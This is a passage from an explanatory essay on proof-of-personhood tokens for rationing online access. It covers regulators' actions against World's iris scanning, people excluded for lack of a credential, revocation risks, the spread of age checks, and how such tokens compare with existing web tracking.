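Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, ordered World in March 2024 to stop collecting personal data. According to Letslaw, the AEPD used Article 66(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows urgent temporary measures. People had complained that World gave them too little information, scanned minors and didn't let them withdraw consent. El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026) reports that World had already scanned the irises of about 400,000 people in Spain, who received cryptocurrency worth around €80 in return. The national court rejected the company's appeal, and in June 2024 the company made a binding commitment to suspend its activity.

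Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, wrote to Spain's data protection regulator about new plans on January 23, 2026, and the regulator replied with a warning (AEPD, 2026). PPC Land dates the warning to February 13 and explains that it was issued under Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR and is neither a fine nor a finding of a violation. The regulator wanted the company to show that its processing was necessary and proportionate. The company then put its plans on hold. El País reports that it had already reopened in Barcelona, but HuffPost's *Tools for Humanity, empresa detrás de Worldcoin, pospone su vuelta a España* describes a return that had not yet begun.

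Bavaria's data protection regulator, BayLDA, is the lead EU regulator for World because the company has its main European establishment in Germany. It had followed the project since spring 2023 because of what it called fundamental data protection risks (BayLDA, 2024). In its decision, it reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation under Article 32 of the GDPR, which covers security, for storing iris codes as plain text from July 24, 2023 to May 14, 2024 (BayLDA, 2025). It also gave the foundation one week after the decision becomes final to erase codes collected up to December 13, 2024.

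World appealed to a court in Ansbach in December 2024 and didn't have to stop operating in the meantime, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. World argues that the regulator judged practices the company has given up. World says it now splits each encrypted code into three pieces, according to Biometric Update.

Kenya's regulator found that Tools for Humanity hadn't carried out the required impact assessment before scanning people, and that paying people in cryptocurrency to register meant they hadn't given their data voluntarily. By January 2026 the regulator had confirmed that the company had deleted the data, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*.

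Portugal suspended World in 2024 after complaints that World was scanning minors, but it has since resumed operating there. Thailand issued its suspension order in November 2025.

World can fix plain-text storage by changing its software. Kenya's objection to payment is harder to meet, since a project that needs millions of people to visit a scanner has to offer them some reason to go. Letting people withdraw consent conflicts with the per-person limit. If World erases someone's iris code but leaves the credential valid, that person can enrol again and hold two credentials. If it also cancels the credential, the person can return with a fresh quota, like someone who reports a lost phone.

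Spain's demand for necessity and proportionality could matter most for rationing. A ticket seller with 1,000 seats can argue that it needs to count people, but a news site that only wants to stop bulk copying would have a harder time justifying iris scans when a looser limit would do.

### People without a credential

Every anchor excludes somebody. Porcelli acknowledges that his design shuts out people living outside the EU and anyone without a device that can run the wallet. If a museum in Madrid sold tickets only to wallet holders, a family living in Mexico couldn't buy any. Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Online Age Verification Is Not the Same as 'Flashing Your ID'* (2024) describes how age checks exclude people without government ID or a usable camera and deter those who fear exposure. World's applicants need no identity document, but they must reach an Orb in a country where World is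 allowed to operate.

In the booking example, suppose five of the 100 customers can't get a credential. When the customer with 900 agents took most of the slots, these five still got one each. With a strict limit of ten per credential, the other 95 can book 950 slots between them, and the five get none even though 50 are left over.

The service could reserve those 50 slots for people who book by phone or at a counter. Staff couldn't reliably check for duplicates, so a cheat might take some of them. But even if the customer with 900 agents took all 50, they would have 60 slots in total, far fewer than 900. A small reserve without strict checks therefore does limited damage, and the operator can adjust its size. Running it takes staff time, though, and 50 slots would be too few if many more people lacked credentials.

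Mozilla's fallback for people without an endorsement is a CAPTCHA or a login. This works for page views, where each visitor needs little. But for a slot worth $10, an open online fallback would let agents in as easily as before.

People who have a credential can also lose it. In Porcelli's design, a state can revoke someone's PID, which stops the next refill. Tokens already in the browser keep working until the issuer's key expires. If the epoch is a month and the state revokes the PID on the third, any remaining tokens work for about four more weeks. Shorter epochs make tokens harder to stockpile, but they also make revocation take effect sooner. Porcelli's planned improvements would hide more from the state, but it could still revoke PIDs.

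Revocation has legitimate uses, such as when someone steals a phone or an office issues a record by mistake, but it becomes dangerous when many services depend on one record. Techdirt's *Privacy‑Preserving Age Verification Falls Apart On Contact With Reality* (2025) describes the argument that revoking a primary credential also revokes everything derived from it, so an authoritarian government could cut off people it disfavours from social media and other services all at once. Minocha and colleagues raise a similar concern about digital driving licences. The current standard doesn't describe how to handle revocation or expiry, and in a poorly designed system a government could cut citizens off from the internet by invalidating their IDs.

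A site can reduce this risk by accepting issuers that don't depend on the same state record. Someone whose government has revoked their PID might then get in with an iris-based credential or a paid subscription. But accepting several issuers would also let some people get several quotas.

### When reading requires proof

A check that operators introduce for scarce goods may spread to things that aren't scarce. Porcelli proposes his check for reading web pages, and sites have a motive to adopt it because, by an estimate he cites, automated traffic made up more than 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025. But one person's visit to a news page takes almost nothing away from anyone else, so the site has little need to count people.

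Age checks have spread beyond pornography to social media. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) describes laws in the United Kingdom, Europe, Australia and the United States that restrict children's social media accounts or require a parent's permission. To apply these laws, a service has to find out which users are adults. Minocha and colleagues report that the social network Bluesky chose to leave Mississippi because of that state's law.

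The evidence that sites adopt checks without a legal duty is weaker. The Georgia Tech summary attributes the checks found in New York to spill-over from other states. But the paper reports providers on only 39 self-labelled adult sites there. The most common was ID.me, which the paper suggests sites were using to verify identity for other purposes. Some spill-over seems likely, but it can't explain most of the 619 sites.

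Sites currently have a commercial reason to avoid strict identity checks. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how different age checks affected 1,635 adults' decisions to view R-rated content. The completion rate was 99 per cent for a tick-box, about half for a face-based age estimate, and only 23 to 27 per cent for a government ID check. People would probably tolerate more to get a medical appointment, but a site that asks for ID for casual reading can expect to lose most of its visitors.

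Anonymous tokens would remove much of that deterrent. A browser can spend them in the background without any action from the reader, so a site can require one without driving away people who have them. This is convenient for those readers, but it also means fewer people are shut out, so the site has less to lose by ignoring them.

### Compared with today's tracking

Mozilla replies that websites already require visitors to identify themselves, often without saying so. Someone who opens a news site in a private window or shops through a VPN may face a block page, a registration form or a series of CAPTCHAs. As CAPTCHAs fail, more sites ask visitors to give an email address, log in through a large platform or turn off their VPN. Each of these demands makes people easier to track across sites, and those who protect their privacy best get the worst treatment. If a token could replace these demands,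 both privacy and access might improve.

World, which recommends its ID for ticketing, dating apps and social media, also says it can verify that people are human without storing their names, government IDs or images. But a World user provides an iris scan to avoid other kinds of identification, whereas a PACT user could rely on a subscription they already have.

It is fair to compare a token with present tracking, and critics who compare it with a web without tracking are setting an unrealistic standard. However, the argument depends on sites replacing their current methods. Sites also fingerprint visitors (recognise them by the details of their browsers and devices) and ask them to log in for advertising and marketing. They would still have those reasons if a token limited requests, so a site could accept the token and continue to collect everything else.

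Researchers could test this once enough sites accept tokens. They could visit the same sites before and after adoption, with and without a token, and count fingerprinting scripts, login walls and puzzles. They could also track similar sites that hadn't adopted tokens, to account for changes that were happening anyway. Minocha and colleagues' comparison of three states shows that this kind of measurement works on hundreds of thousands of pages. Page visits would miss tracking that happens only on a site's servers, so auditors would also have to inspect what data a sample of sites keep.

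An experiment like Lin and colleagues' could measure access by randomly assigning people to sites that require a token, a login or a puzzle, then recording who gets in and what they have to disclose. The participants would have to include people without a wallet, people with old phones and people who use Tor or a screen reader. Researchers would need to report these groups' results separately, because average access could improve even as these groups lost access.
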